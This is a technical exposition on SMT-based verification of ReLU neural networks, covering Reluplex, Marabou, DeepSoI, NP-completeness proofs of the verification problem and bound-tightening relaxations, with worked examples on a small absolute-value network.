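| Rule | Condition | Effect |
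|---|---|---|
| Update_b | The pair is broken, vᵇ is non-basic and vᶠ ≥ 0 | Set vᵇ to the value of vᶠ |
| Update_f | The pair is broken and vᶠ is non-basic | Set vᶠ to max(0, vᵇ) |
| PivotForRelu | A variable of some pair is basic | Exchange it with a non-basic variable in its equation |
| ReluSplit | vᵇ has a negative lower bound and a positive upper bound | Create two configurations, one with vᵇ ≥ 0 and one with vᵇ ≤ 0 |
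| ReluSuccess | Every variable is within its bounds and no pair is broken | Answer sat |

If a neuron has vᵇ = −2 and vᶠ = 1, Update_b sets vᵇ to 1, which makes the neuron active, while Update_f sets vᶠ to 0, which makes it inactive. Either repair is in effect a guess at the phase, but it changes no bounds, so a later step can reverse it without backtracking. A split, by contrast, changes the bounds, and the solver may have to check both cases.

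PivotForRelu is necessary because the solver can set only non-basic variables directly. When both variables of a broken pair are basic, neither repair applies until the solver swaps one of them with a non-basic variable.

The rules do not specify an order. The program by Katz and colleagues first brings all variables within their bounds, then repairs a broken pair, which may push other variables out again. For each pair, it counts the repairs and the pivots made for them, and it splits on the pair when the count reaches 5, a threshold found by experiment. It manages the splits through a simple version of splitting on demand. Without splits, the solver could repair the same pairs forever, but splitting on every pair at once would reproduce the 2ⁿ cases of the disjunctive encoding.

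They also describe a shortcut for neurons whose phase is almost certain. If the lower bound of vᵇ is −0.001, the solver can raise it to 0 and treat the neuron as active. Any solution it then finds also solves the original query. An unsat answer to the restricted query does not prove the original unsatisfiable, because there may still be a solution in which vᵇ is negative.

### The small network, solved without a split

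Katz and colleagues demonstrate the rules by asking whether the small network has an input in [0, 1] with an output in [0.5, 1]. The answer should be sat. The paper describes the network as the identity rather than |x|, but the two are equal on [0, 1], so the answer is the same.

The initial tableau has three basic variables, one for each equation of the network:

```
a₁ = −x + v₁ᵇ
a₂ = x + v₂ᵇ
a₃ = −v₁ᶠ − v₂ᶠ + y
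```

The lower and upper bounds of each aᵢ are both 0, which enforces the network's equations. The other bounds are 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 1, v₁ᶠ ≥ 0 and v₂ᶠ ≥ 0. The variables v₁ᵇ and v₂ᵇ are unbounded.

**Step 1.** With all variables at 0, y is too low. It is non-basic, so the solver updates it to 0.5. This raises a₃ to 0.5, above its upper bound of 0.

**Step 2.** The solver pivots a₃ with v₁ᶠ and updates a₃ back to 0, which gives v₁ᶠ = 0.5.

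```
a₁ = −x + v₁ᵇ
a₂ = x + v₂ᵇ
v₁ᶠ = −v₂ᶠ + y − a₃
```

All variables are now within their bounds, and simplex would stop here. But v₁ᵇ is 0 while v₁ᶠ is 0.5, so the first pair violates its ReLU constraint.

**Step 3.** Since v₁ᵇ is non-basic, Update_b applies and sets it to 0.5. Both ReLU pairs now hold. The tableau stays the same, but a₁ rises to 0.5, which is out of bounds.

**Step 4.** The solver pivots a₁ with x and updates a₁ to 0. This gives x = 0.5, and it raises a₂ to 0.5.

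```
x = v₁ᵇ − a₁
a₂ = v₁ᵇ + v₂ᵇ − a₁
v₁ᶠ = −v₂ᶠ + y − a₃
```

**Step 5.** The solver pivots a₂ with v₂ᵇ and updates a₂ to 0, which gives v₂ᵇ = −0.5.

```
x = v₁ᵇ − a₁
v₂ᵇ = −v₁ᵇ + a₁ + a₂
v₁ᶠ = −v₂ᶠ + y − a₃
```

The second neuron now has a negative input and an output of 0, as it should. ReluSuccess applies, and the answer is sat with x = 0.5. The values after each step are:

| Step | x | v₁ᵇ | v₁ᶠ | v₂ᵇ | v₂ᶠ | y | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
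|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The solver never decided between the phases of either neuron. This was partly luck, because both x and v₁ᵇ had slack in step 4, so it could have pivoted a₁ with either. If the solver had chosen v₁ᵇ, the tableau would have contained v₁ᵇ = x + a₁, and updating a₁ to 0 would have returned v₁ᵇ to 0, undoing the repair from step 3. The solver could then use PivotForRelu to exchange v₁ᵇ with a₁, apply Update_b again and return to the same state. Each round adds to the pair's count, so with a threshold of 5 the third repair would trigger a split and end the loop.

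### Soundness, completeness and termination

Because a split produces two configurations, a run of Reluplex forms a tree. Each node of this derivation tree is a configuration, and its children result from applying one rule to it. The tree is a refutation if every leaf is unsat and a witness if at least one leaf is sat. Soundness means that refutations exist only for unsatisfiable queries and witnesses only for satisfiable ones. Completeness means that every query has a refutation or a witness.

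Sat answers are sound because any assignment that meets the conditions of ReluSuccess also satisfies the original equations, bounds and ReLUs. The assignment always satisfies the tableau, and pivoting never changes which assignments satisfy it. Bounds only become tighter, and R never changes.

An unsat answer is correct because a query with a solution never has a refutation. Suppose a solution exists. At each split, its value of vᵇ is either at least 0 or at most 0, so it stays within the bounds of at least one child. Following those children leads to a leaf that still admits the solution. Failure cannot apply there. For example, Failure could require a basic variable to be below its lower bound even though every other variable in its equation is already as far as its bounds allow in the direction that would raise it. The solution obeys the same equation and bounds, so its value for the basic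 variable would also be too low, which is a contradiction.

The completeness argument uses a naive strategy of splitting on every ReLU first, then running simplex on each leaf. According to the paper, fixing all the phases makes each leaf an ordinary linear problem whose solutions also satisfy the ReLUs, and simplex with Bland's rule determines in finitely many steps whether it has a solution.

The split rule printed in 2017 does not support this argument. It changes only the bounds of vᵇ and never connects vᶠ to it. Consider the unsatisfiable query from the preceding sections, with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5, and the assignment

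v₁ᶠ = y = 1.5, with all other variables 0.

This assignment satisfies the linear equations and all the bounds but breaks the first ReLU. Splitting on both neurons doesn't exclude it, since vᵇ = 0 is allowed on either side of each split. All four leaves still admit the assignment, so Failure can never apply and Reluplex with these rules can never answer unsat. The same holds for every query whose linear part has a solution on its own. The program evidently did more than the printed rule, because it returned unsat for many properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

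Katz and colleagues corrected the rule in the journal version (*Formal Methods in System Design*, February 2022, copyright 2021), and changed the subtitle from "an efficient SMT solver for verifying deep neural networks" to "a calculus for reasoning about deep neural networks". In the new ReluSplit, the inactive case sets the upper bound of vᵇ and both bounds of vᶠ to 0. The active case sets the lower bound of vᵇ to 0 and adds the equation vᶠ = vᵇ to the tableau. For the query above, the leaf with neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive now has v₁ᶠ = v₁ᵇ = x and v₂ᶠ = 0, so y = x ≤ 1 and the Failure rule applies. The rule applies in the other three leaves for similar reasons.

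The proofs changed accordingly. Since a split can add an equation, a later tableau may have fewer solutions than the first, so the lemma now guarantees only that every solution of the later tableau also satisfies the first. The lemma behind the unsat case now covers only assignments that satisfy the ReLU constraints, which excludes false solutions like the one above. The journal version also has a second Failure rule, which returns unsat as soon as a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound.

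Completeness guarantees that a finished derivation exists, but a particular strategy might still fail to find it. Reluplex's strategy terminates because Bland's rule keeps each simplex run between repairs finite, and because the solver repairs a ReLU pair only a fixed number of times, called the threshold, before splitting on it. After the split, the pair holds whenever all variables are within their bounds, so it never needs another repair. With 300 ReLUs and a threshold of 5, a single branch of the tree contains at most 300 splits and 1,500 repair steps. The number of branches is also finite, but it can be as large as 2³⁰⁰.

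The ACAS Xu runs stayed well below that limit. For each property, the maximum depth of nested splits was averaged over the networks tested, and the highest of these averages was 69. The repairs were not the only reason, because Reluplex also tightened bounds as it ran, which fixed many phases without a split.

### Marabou

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, first appeared in 2019. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes that first version as a from-scratch reimplementation of the Reluplex procedure with its own linear programming engine. Reluplex had used GLPK, an open-source solver for linear programs (problems of optimizing a linear function under linear constraints). Translating queries and results between Reluplex and GLPK took a lot of time. An off-the-shelf simplex solver also tends to set variables to their bounds, while a ReLU may need a value in between.

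Marabou kept Reluplex's main loop. If a constraint had needed too many repairs, Marabou split on it. Otherwise, it took a simplex step if a linear constraint was violated or a repair step if a ReLU constraint was violated, and it returned sat when all constraints held.

Marabou also generalised the ReLU pair to any piecewise-linear function for which a programmer supplies four operations: checking whether the current values satisfy the function, proposing repairs, listing the linear cases for a split, and deriving tighter bounds. For a ReLU, the proposed repairs are the two updates from Reluplex. For y = max(p, q), the cases are y = p with p ≥ q, and y = q with q ≥ p. The 2019 version included ReLU and max.

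Marabou also uses the network's layer structure, whereas Reluplex treats its input as a flat collection of equations and ReLU pairs. Keeping the layers lets Marabou express bounds on a hidden neuron in terms of the network's inputs, which is often much more informative than examining one equation at a time.

### Replacing repairs with a cost function

The loop in the worked example, where a pivot undid the repair of v₁ᵇ, is a general weakness of Reluplex. Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, point out that repairing a ReLU can violate the linear constraints again, so the solver alternates between correcting the two until it splits. Each repair changes one neuron without accounting for the effect on the rest. Their method instead measures the total violation across all the ReLUs and uses the linear solver to reduce it.

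The method starts from a linear relaxation. If vᵇ lies between a negative l and a positive u, three inequalities replace the ReLU:

vᶠ ≥ 0, vᶠ ≥ vᵇ, vᶠ ≤ u(vᵇ − l)/(u − l).

They describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU on that interval. The error of a neuron is

min(vᶠ − vᵇ, vᶠ),

where the first term is the error if the neuron is active and the second is the error if it is inactive. Within the triangle this is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the ReLU holds. The sum of infeasibilities is the total error over all neurons. The query is satisfiable exactly when this sum can reach zero within the relaxation.

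A linear solver cannot minimise the sum directly because it contains a "min". But once one of the two terms is chosen for every neuron, the sum becomes linear, and the second phase of simplex, which Reluplex did not need, can minimise it. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose the terms for n neurons, and the procedure, called DeepSoI, searches among them at random. It switches the term of one neuron, minimises the new function and compares the two minima. It always accepts a switch that lowers the minimum. If the minimum rises by Δ, it accepts the switch with probability exp(−βΔ), so it can leave a choice of terms that no single switch improves. In the experiments β was 10, so a rise of 0.1 had about a 37% chance of acceptance.

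The small network shows how this avoids the loop. Let the input range over [−1, 1] and require an output between 0.5 and 1. The linear solver may start with v₁ᶠ = y = 0.5 and everything else at 0, the same mismatch as after step 2 above. If DeepSoI chooses the active term for both neurons, the function to minimise is

(v₁ᶠ − v₁ᵇ) + (v₂ᶠ − v₂ᵇ) = y,

because v₁ᵇ and v₂ᵇ cancel. Its minimum is 0.5, so this choice does not lead to a solution. Switching neuron 2 to its inactive term gives (v₁ᶠ − v₁ᵇ) + v₂ᶠ = y − x. The minimum is now 0, which the linear solver reaches where x = y, for instance at x = 0.5. Both ReLUs hold there, and the answer is sat. Switching neuron 1 instead would have led to a negative input such as −0.5. In either case the linear solver moves x and the neuron values together, so it has no separate repair to undo.

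Given unlimited time, the random search would try every combination of terms, so the probability of finding an existing solution approaches 1. But there is no guarantee of how soon it will find one, and it could prove unsat only by trying every combination. DeepSoI therefore runs at each node of a search tree and stops after a small number of rejected switches (two in the experiments). As it runs, it keeps a moving average of how much each neuron's switches changed the minimum, and the solver then splits on the neuron with the largest average.

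Wu and colleagues tested this on 990 queries about image classifiers and networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway, with an hour of processor time for each query. A baseline that used the relaxation and splitting but no cost function solved 463. Adding DeepSoI with the same rule for choosing splits raised this to 711, and the new rule raised it to 730. Encoding the queries as mixed integer problems for Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved 673. In a comparison with ERAN, a verifier that relies more on computing bounds, DeepSoI's advantage came mostly from satisfiable queries, as one would expect of a method that searches for a counterexample. ERAN was ahead at time limits under about 30 seconds, probably because DeepSoI spends longer at each node before it splits.

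None of these baselines was Reluplex with its repairs, so the figures do not directly compare Reluplex with DeepSoI. But Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms Reluplex in practice, and they have made DeepSoI the default in Marabou 2.0.

### Marabou 2.0

The current design has several cooperating parts:

| Component | Task |
|---|---|
| Preprocessor | Simplifies the query, tightens bounds, and removes constant or duplicate variables |
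| Search engine | Splits on piecewise-linear constraints and runs DeepSoI at each node |
| Network-level reasoner | Computes bounds layer by layer whenever the search reaches a new node |
| Optimiser interface | Passes linear or mixed integer problems to Gurobi, if the user has it |
| Refinement solver | Treats sigmoid and tanh more precisely than a single relaxation can |
| Thread manager | Distributes parts of a query, or copies of it, over several processors |

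Marabou keeps Reluplex's overall plan of searching for an assignment while leaving most phases open, and it still includes a simplex engine. By default, it no longer uses the updates that repaired individual pairs, and Gurobi can replace the simplex engine for solving the linear problems. Users can also skip the search and have Marabou pass the entire query to Gurobi as a mixed integer problem. Wu and colleagues added this mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own search tend to do well on different queries.

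Marabou 2.0 also has a new way to split. Adding an equation for the active phase, as the corrected Reluplex rule does, forces the simplex engine to rebuild its tableau. The preprocessor now introduces a variable a for each ReLU before the search begins, with

a = vᶠ − vᵇ, a ≥ 0 and vᶠ ≥ 0.

The ReLU constraint holds exactly when a or vᶠ is zero. To make the neuron active, the solver lowers the upper bound of a to 0, and to make it inactive, it lowers the upper bound of vᶠ to 0. A split changes only bounds, as in the faulty rule of 2017, but the equation that ties vᶠ to vᵇ is already in the tableau. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than 50%. The solver also needs much less memory, because it no longer has to save the whole tableau at each split to restore it later.

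"Marabou 2.0: A Versatile Formal Analyzer of Neural Networks" compares version 2.0 with an early version of Marabou on 745 queries from four applications, using a single processor core and no external solver. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. These figures measure the redesign as a whole, so they do not show how much DeepSoI, the new splits or the network-level reasoner contributed.

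Marabou now supports twelve constraint types, up from two. The complete search handles eight of them: ReLU, leaky ReLU (which has a small slope instead of zero for negative inputs), max, absolute value, sign, rounding, clipping to an interval, and general "or" combinations of linear constraints. A user could therefore enter the small network's function as a single absolute-value constraint. The other four are sigmoid, tanh, softmax and products of two variables. These are not piecewise linear, so no finite number of splits turns them into linear constraints, and Marabou relies on relaxations instead. The refinement solver tightens the relaxation for sigmoid and tanh wherever it allows a false counterexample, but does not yet do this for softmax or products.

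Marabou can work in parallel by dividing a query into independent parts. By default it splits the input region if the network has at most ten inputs, and splits on constraints otherwise. Alternatively, several processors can attempt the same query with different random seeds, which makes sense because part of the search is now random.

Marabou 2.0 lacked a full clause-learning engine, although its developers were working on one. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, have since connected Marabou to CaDiCaL, a modern SAT solver, using DPLL(T) with clause learning. CaDiCaL searches over the phases of the neurons, and Marabou serves as the theory solver. Only the phases become Boolean variables, while the linear constraints stay inside Marabou, so the SAT solver handles far fewer atoms than in the disjunctive encoding. PICID currently supports only ReLU networks.

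## How hard the verification question is

Every solver described so far can need exponentially many steps on some queries. In an appendix to the Reluplex paper, Katz and colleagues claim that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, which would make it unlikely that any solver avoids this. The claim is true, but the published proof has a gap in each of its two halves. The repairs are short and help show what makes a query hard.

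### What NP-completeness means

Complexity theory studies how the running time of an algorithm grows with the length n of its input. An algorithm is polynomial if its running time stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. An exponential running time such as 2ⁿ grows far faster, doubling whenever n rises by one.

A yes/no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Boolean satisfiability is in NP because a satisfying truth assignment is a certificate. Checking the assignment takes a single pass through the formula, though finding one may take very long.

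A question is NP-hard if every question in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time without changing the answer, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete question would therefore yield one for all of them. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A question can be proved NP-hard by translating a known NP-hard question into it in polynomial time. The usual choice is 3-SAT, which is satisfiability for formulas whose clauses have three literals each.

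NP requires short, efficiently checkable evidence only for "yes" answers. For a verification query, "yes" means sat, and a counterexample is natural evidence for it. An unsat answer, which means the property holds, has no obvious short evidence. If NP differs from co-NP, as most researchers expect, some true properties of networks have no short proof in any proof system. Counting the counterexamples or measuring their volume is thought to be harder still.

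### From a formula to a network

Take a 3-SAT formula with v variables and c clauses. Katz and colleagues give the network one input for each variable and assume at first that every input is 0 (false) or 1 (true). They then assemble the network from three kinds of small component, called gadgets:

| Gadget | Formula |
|---|---|
| not | 1 − x |
| or | 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) |
| and | y₁ + … + y_c, with the requirement that the sum equal c |

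Here q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's three literals, and each yⱼ is the output of the "or" gadget for clause j. If all three literals are 0, the maximum is 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If at least one literal is 1, the maximum is 0 and the gadget outputs 1. The gadget needs a ReLU because a plain sum would give 3 for a clause with three true literals, and the surplus could offset the 0 from a false clause elsewhere.

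The outputs of the c clauses add up to c only if every clause is true. So if the inputs are 0 or 1, the query "can the output equal c?" is sat exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

### The step that fails

A network's inputs are real numbers, and a conjunction of linear constraints cannot restrict x to the two values 0 and 1 without also allowing everything in between. Katz and colleagues limit x to [0, 1], choose a very small ε > 0 and add another gadget for each input:

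max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε).

They require its value to lie in [0, ε] and state that this forces x to be within ε of 0 or of 1.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, point out that x = 2ε gives the value 0, which the requirement allows. In fact, for ε up to 1/2, every x in [0, 1] meets the requirement. At most one of the two terms is positive at a time, and the first is at most ε because x ≥ 0, while the second is at most ε because x ≤ 1.

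As a result, the query is sat for every formula. When all inputs are 1/2, each literal is also 1/2, negated or not. The three literals of a clause then add up to 3/2, and the "or" gadget outputs 1 − max(0, −1/2) = 1. Every clause therefore appears to be true, even in (p ∨ p ∨ p) ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬p ∨ ¬p), which is equivalent to "p and not p".

Requiring the gadget's value to equal ε fixes this. For ε below 1/2, the value is ε − x near 0, zero in the middle and x − 1 + ε near 1, so it reaches ε only at x = 0 and x = 1. This forces each input to be exactly 0 or 1, and the rest of the construction works as first described. For "p and not p", either value of x makes one clause output 0, so the sum is 1 instead of 2 and the query is unsat.

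Sälzer and Lange use the case ε = 1/2, where the gadget computes |x − 1/2|. This is the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) from the earlier sections with its input shifted by 1/2. They subtract 1/2 and require the result to be 0. Katz and colleagues also repaired this step, slightly differently, in the journal version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange found a related flaw in a 2018 proof by Wenjie Ruan and colleagues. The proof treats every negative number as "false", so −3 and −1 mean the same thing, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1, which mean different things.

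### A certificate of bounded size

The other half of the proof must show that the question is in NP. Katz and colleagues propose the violating input as the certificate, since running the network checks it. But a certificate must have polynomial length, and a real number can have infinitely many digits. Even if a rational counterexample exists, its numerators and denominators might be too large to write in polynomial length. Neither version of the Reluplex paper gives a bound on their size.

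Sälzer and Lange use the phases of the neurons as the certificate instead. Fixing every phase leaves only linear constraints, and linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether they have a solution. The certificate needs one bit per neuron, or 300 bits for an ACAS Xu network.

For the small network with −2 ≤ x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5, the certificate is "neuron 1 inactive, neuron 2 active". The constraints become x ≤ 0 and y = −x, and x = −2 solves them.

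This argument also supplies the missing bound, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. Every sat query therefore has a counterexample of polynomial length, so the original certificate was acceptable. The journal version of Sälzer and Lange's paper, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extends the argument to all piecewise linear activation functions. It also allows "or" in the specification, as robustness queries require, by recording in the certificate which alternative holds.

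Verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is at most a fixed k, because a solver can try all 2ᵏ combinations of phases and solve one linear program for each. The running time of this method grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs, but only polynomially with the number of inputs and weights.

### How small a hard network can be

One might hope that shallow networks are easier. Sälzer and Lange rule this out with a network that has one hidden layer and one output:

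y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − qⱼ₁ − qⱼ₂ − qⱼ₃).

The first sum uses two ReLUs for each variable and the second uses one for each clause, so the network has 2v + c ReLUs. For inputs between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most v/2, which it reaches only if every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative, and at such inputs it is zero only if every clause is true. The output y can therefore equal v/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For "p and not p", the output never exceeds 1/6, which is below the 1/2 needed for satisfiability.

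With 300 ReLUs, as many as in an ACAS Xu network, this construction can represent a formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses.

The problem also stays NP-hard if all weights and biases come from {−a, 0, b}, for any positive rational numbers a and b. This includes networks whose weights and biases are all −1, 0 or 1. It remains NP-hard if no neuron has more than two inputs with non-zero weights. In all these cases, each constraint on an input or output involves only one variable, so the difficulty does not come from a complicated specification.

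### The reduction as a test for verifiers

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned this kind of reduction into SAT ReLU, a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, a program generates 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables and between one and five times as many clauses. It translates each formula, with v variables and c clauses, into a network with one hidden layer of 2v + c neurons and two outputs. Requiring the first output to be at least 1 checks the clauses, and requiring the second to be at most 0 excludes inputs other than 0 and 1.

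The purpose is to find bugs in the verifiers. Nobody knows the correct answer to most benchmarks in advance, so a wrong unsat result can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Here the answers are known from the formulas.

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 queries. Four other tools found counterexamples for 49 or 50 of the satisfiable formulas but proved unsatisfiability for at most one formula. A search can find a counterexample by luck, whereas a proof of unsatisfiability has to account for every input. Three tools received penalties for incorrect answers, one of them on 42 queries.

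The largest of these networks has at most 700 hidden neurons, and formulas with 100 variables are small for a modern SAT solver. The perfect scores therefore indicate that the tools handle this encoding well, but they provide little evidence of how the tools would perform on formulas that are hard for SAT solvers.

### Networks without ReLUs

In a binarised network, every weight and every activation is −1 or +1. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes work by Nina Narodytska and colleagues that translates such networks directly into Boolean satisfiability, with no theory solver.

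The translation rests on counting. A product wᵢxᵢ is +1 if the weight and the input agree and −1 if they differ. The sign of the weighted sum therefore depends only on how many inputs agree with their weights. Consider a neuron with weights +1, −1, +1 and no bias, and let the atom pᵢ mean "input i is +1". The neuron outputs +1 exactly when at least two of the literals p₁, ¬p₂ and p₃ are true. With an atom o for "the output is +1", six clauses express this:

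```
¬o ∨ p₁ ∨ ¬p₂      o ∨ ¬p₁ ∨ p₂
¬o ∨ p₁ ∨ p₃       o ∨ ¬p₁ ∨ ¬p₃
¬o ∨ ¬p₂ ∨ p₃      o ∨ p₂ ∨ ¬p₃
```

For a neuron with hundreds of inputs, listing every combination would take far too many clauses, so an encoder adds atoms that keep a running count. This encoding is exact and needs no real arithmetic, but the worst case is still exponential, because a neuron that outputs +1 when at least one of three literals is true computes a 3-SAT clause.

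According to Huang and colleagues, the approach worked on medium-sized image classifiers. Results were less encouraging in the 2026 competition, which included 45 robustness queries on three binarised traffic-sign recognition networks with about 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters each. The best tool found counterexamples for 36 queries, and no tool proved any query unsat. These networks take ordinary images as input, and two contain some real-valued parameters, so they do not reduce to pure Boolean logic as neatly as the neuron above.

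It is unclear whether any algorithm can always answer the verification question correctly for sigmoid networks. A theory is decidable if some algorithm determines in finitely many steps whether any given formula is true in it. Alfred Tarski proved that the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication is decidable, and asked whether it stays decidable when the exponential function is added. The question, open since the 1950s, was still unanswered in 2023. That year, Isac, Zohar and colleagues proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that verification is decidable for networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a function called NLReLU if and only if Tarski's theory with the exponential function is decidable.

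One direction is simple. The equation y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1)·y = eˣ, so an algorithm for Tarski's theory could answer queries about sigmoids, and similar equations cover the other functions. For the converse, Isac and colleagues show that the activation functions can jointly express the logarithm. NLReLU(x) is ln(max(0, x) + 1), and for x between 0 and 1,

sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

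The terms ln(1 − x) and ln(1 + x) cancel. Because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, the linear arithmetic of a network is enough to define products as well. Together with an earlier theorem about a restricted exponential function, this recovers Tarski's theory.

The proof of the converse relies on NLReLU, which few networks use. It does not establish whether verification is as hard as Tarski's problem for networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Verification is decidable for networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoids.

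With a small error tolerance ε, the question becomes whether an output can reach −ε instead of exactly 0, and this problem is NP-complete for sigmoid as well as ReLU networks. A tool can then always finish, but a "yes" may mean only that an output comes close to the threshold.

### What worst-case hardness predicts

NP-completeness concerns the hardest queries of each size. It means that nobody is likely to find a verifier that is fast on every ReLU network, but it does not predict how long it will take to verify a particular trained network. The hard networks in the proofs have weights chosen to represent a formula, and nothing in training steers the weights toward such values.

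In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries within a limit of about two minutes per query, although the 300 ReLUs in each network allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of phases. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also proved the property in all 18 queries about VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

Much smaller networks can be harder. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries about six seven-layer image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. For two networks trained to resist small changes to the pixels, it timed out on 14.3% of queries about the wider one and 6.6% about the narrower one. For two trained to resist changes four times as large, the rate was 1.3% at both widths. Training evidently affects the difficulty at least as much as size does.

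The result for a bounded number of ReLUs suggests why. A neuron needs a case split only if its input changes sign within the region in the query, and when that region is small, even a large network may have few such neurons.

The same function can also be easy or hard to verify depending on how the network represents it. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more neurons with undetermined phases. On a benchmark of 120 original and rewritten queries, two tools still solved every query, but several others solved fewer than half.

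## Bound tightening and conflict learning over neuron phases

A solver computes bounds on neuron values to find the neurons that need no case split, and every split tightens those bounds. It can also record combinations of phases that it finds to be impossible and avoid them in the rest of the search.

### Interval bounds

Katz and colleagues derive bounds from the rows of the simplex tableau. In a row z = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, the sum is largest when every variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper bound and every variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower bound. With l and u for lower and upper bounds, this gives

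u(z) = Σ cᵢ·u(xᵢ) over the positive cᵢ + Σ cᵢ·l(xᵢ) over the negative cᵢ.

Swapping l and u on the right-hand side gives the lower bound. The solver keeps a new bound if it is tighter than the old one. The rule holds regardless of the variables' current values, so the solver can apply it at any point in the search.

Bounds can fix a neuron's phase. If the lower bound of vᵇ or of vᶠ is positive, the neuron is active in every remaining solution. If the upper bound of vᵇ is zero or less, the output is zero and the solver can treat the neuron as inactive. In both cases the ReLU becomes a linear equation, which may tighten the bounds of other neurons and fix their phases too. Reluplex tightens bounds using one row after each pivot and the whole tableau every few thousand pivots. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to fix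 the phases of all the others.

In the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), x lies in [−1, 1] and the output y is required to be at least 1.5. Both neurons have inputs in [−1, 1], so their outputs lie in [0, 1] and y is at most 2. These bounds don't rule out y ≥ 1.5 or fix the phase of either neuron. The upper bound is loose because y = 2 would need x = 1 for the first neuron and x = −1 for the second, and interval bounds ignore that both neurons depend on the same x.

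A single split on neuron 1 settles the query. If neuron 1 is active, then x ≥ 0, so neuron 2 is inactive and y = x ≤ 1. If neuron 1 is inactive, its output is 0 and y equals the output of neuron 2, which is at most 1.

The solver could avoid this split by working backwards from the output. Since y ≥ 1.5 and v₂ᶠ ≤ 1, the row v₁ᶠ = y − v₂ᶠ gives v₁ᶠ ≥ 0.5. Neuron 1 is therefore active and x ≥ 0.5, so neuron 2 is inactive and y is at most 1, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5. But this works only because the network is tiny. In the larger network that computes |x₁| + … + |xₘ|, with an output of at least m + 0.5 required, the same step gives each neuron a lower bound of 1.5 − m. This bound is negative for m ≥ 2, so interval propagation can't fix the phase of any neuron, either forwards or backwards.

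### The triangle relaxation

A relaxation that keeps the connection to x does better. Rüdiger Ehlers introduced one in 2017 with the solver Planet, in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, and it is the same triangle that DeepSoI later used. Its upper edge,

vᶠ ≤ u(vᵇ − l)/(u − l),

is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), the two ends of the ReLU's graph when its input lies between l < 0 and u > 0. No smaller convex region contains the graph.

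In the small network, l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, so the upper edges are v₁ᶠ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and v₂ᶠ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which refutes the query without any split.

| Method | Upper bound on y | Splits needed to refute y ≥ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, from input to output | 2 | 1 |
| Triangle relaxation | 1 | 0 |

The gain grows with the size of the network. For |x₁| + … + |xₘ|, each pair of neurons contributes at most 1, so y ≤ m and a single linear program refutes the query. A solver using the disjunctive encoding had to exclude all 2²ᵐ phase combinations one at a time.

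The triangle is larger when l and u are farther apart, so tighter bounds also give a tighter relaxation. Planet starts from interval bounds, then minimises and maximises every neuron's value subject to the triangles and the constraints of the query. It rebuilds the triangles with the new bounds and repeats until the bounds hardly change. Including the negated property among the constraints gives tighter bounds than using the network alone.

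Some queries still need splits. The 3-SAT construction in the preceding section turned the formula "p and not p" into the network

y = |x − 1/2| − max(0, 1 − 3x) − max(0, 3x − 2),

with x in [0, 1] and the question whether y can reach 1/2. The relaxation allows |x − 1/2| to take the value 1/2 for every x, and at x = 1/2 it allows both maxima to be zero. Its upper bound is therefore 1/2, which refutes nothing. Splitting at x = 1/2 makes the absolute value linear on each side, and the bound falls to 1/6 on both.

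### Branch and bound

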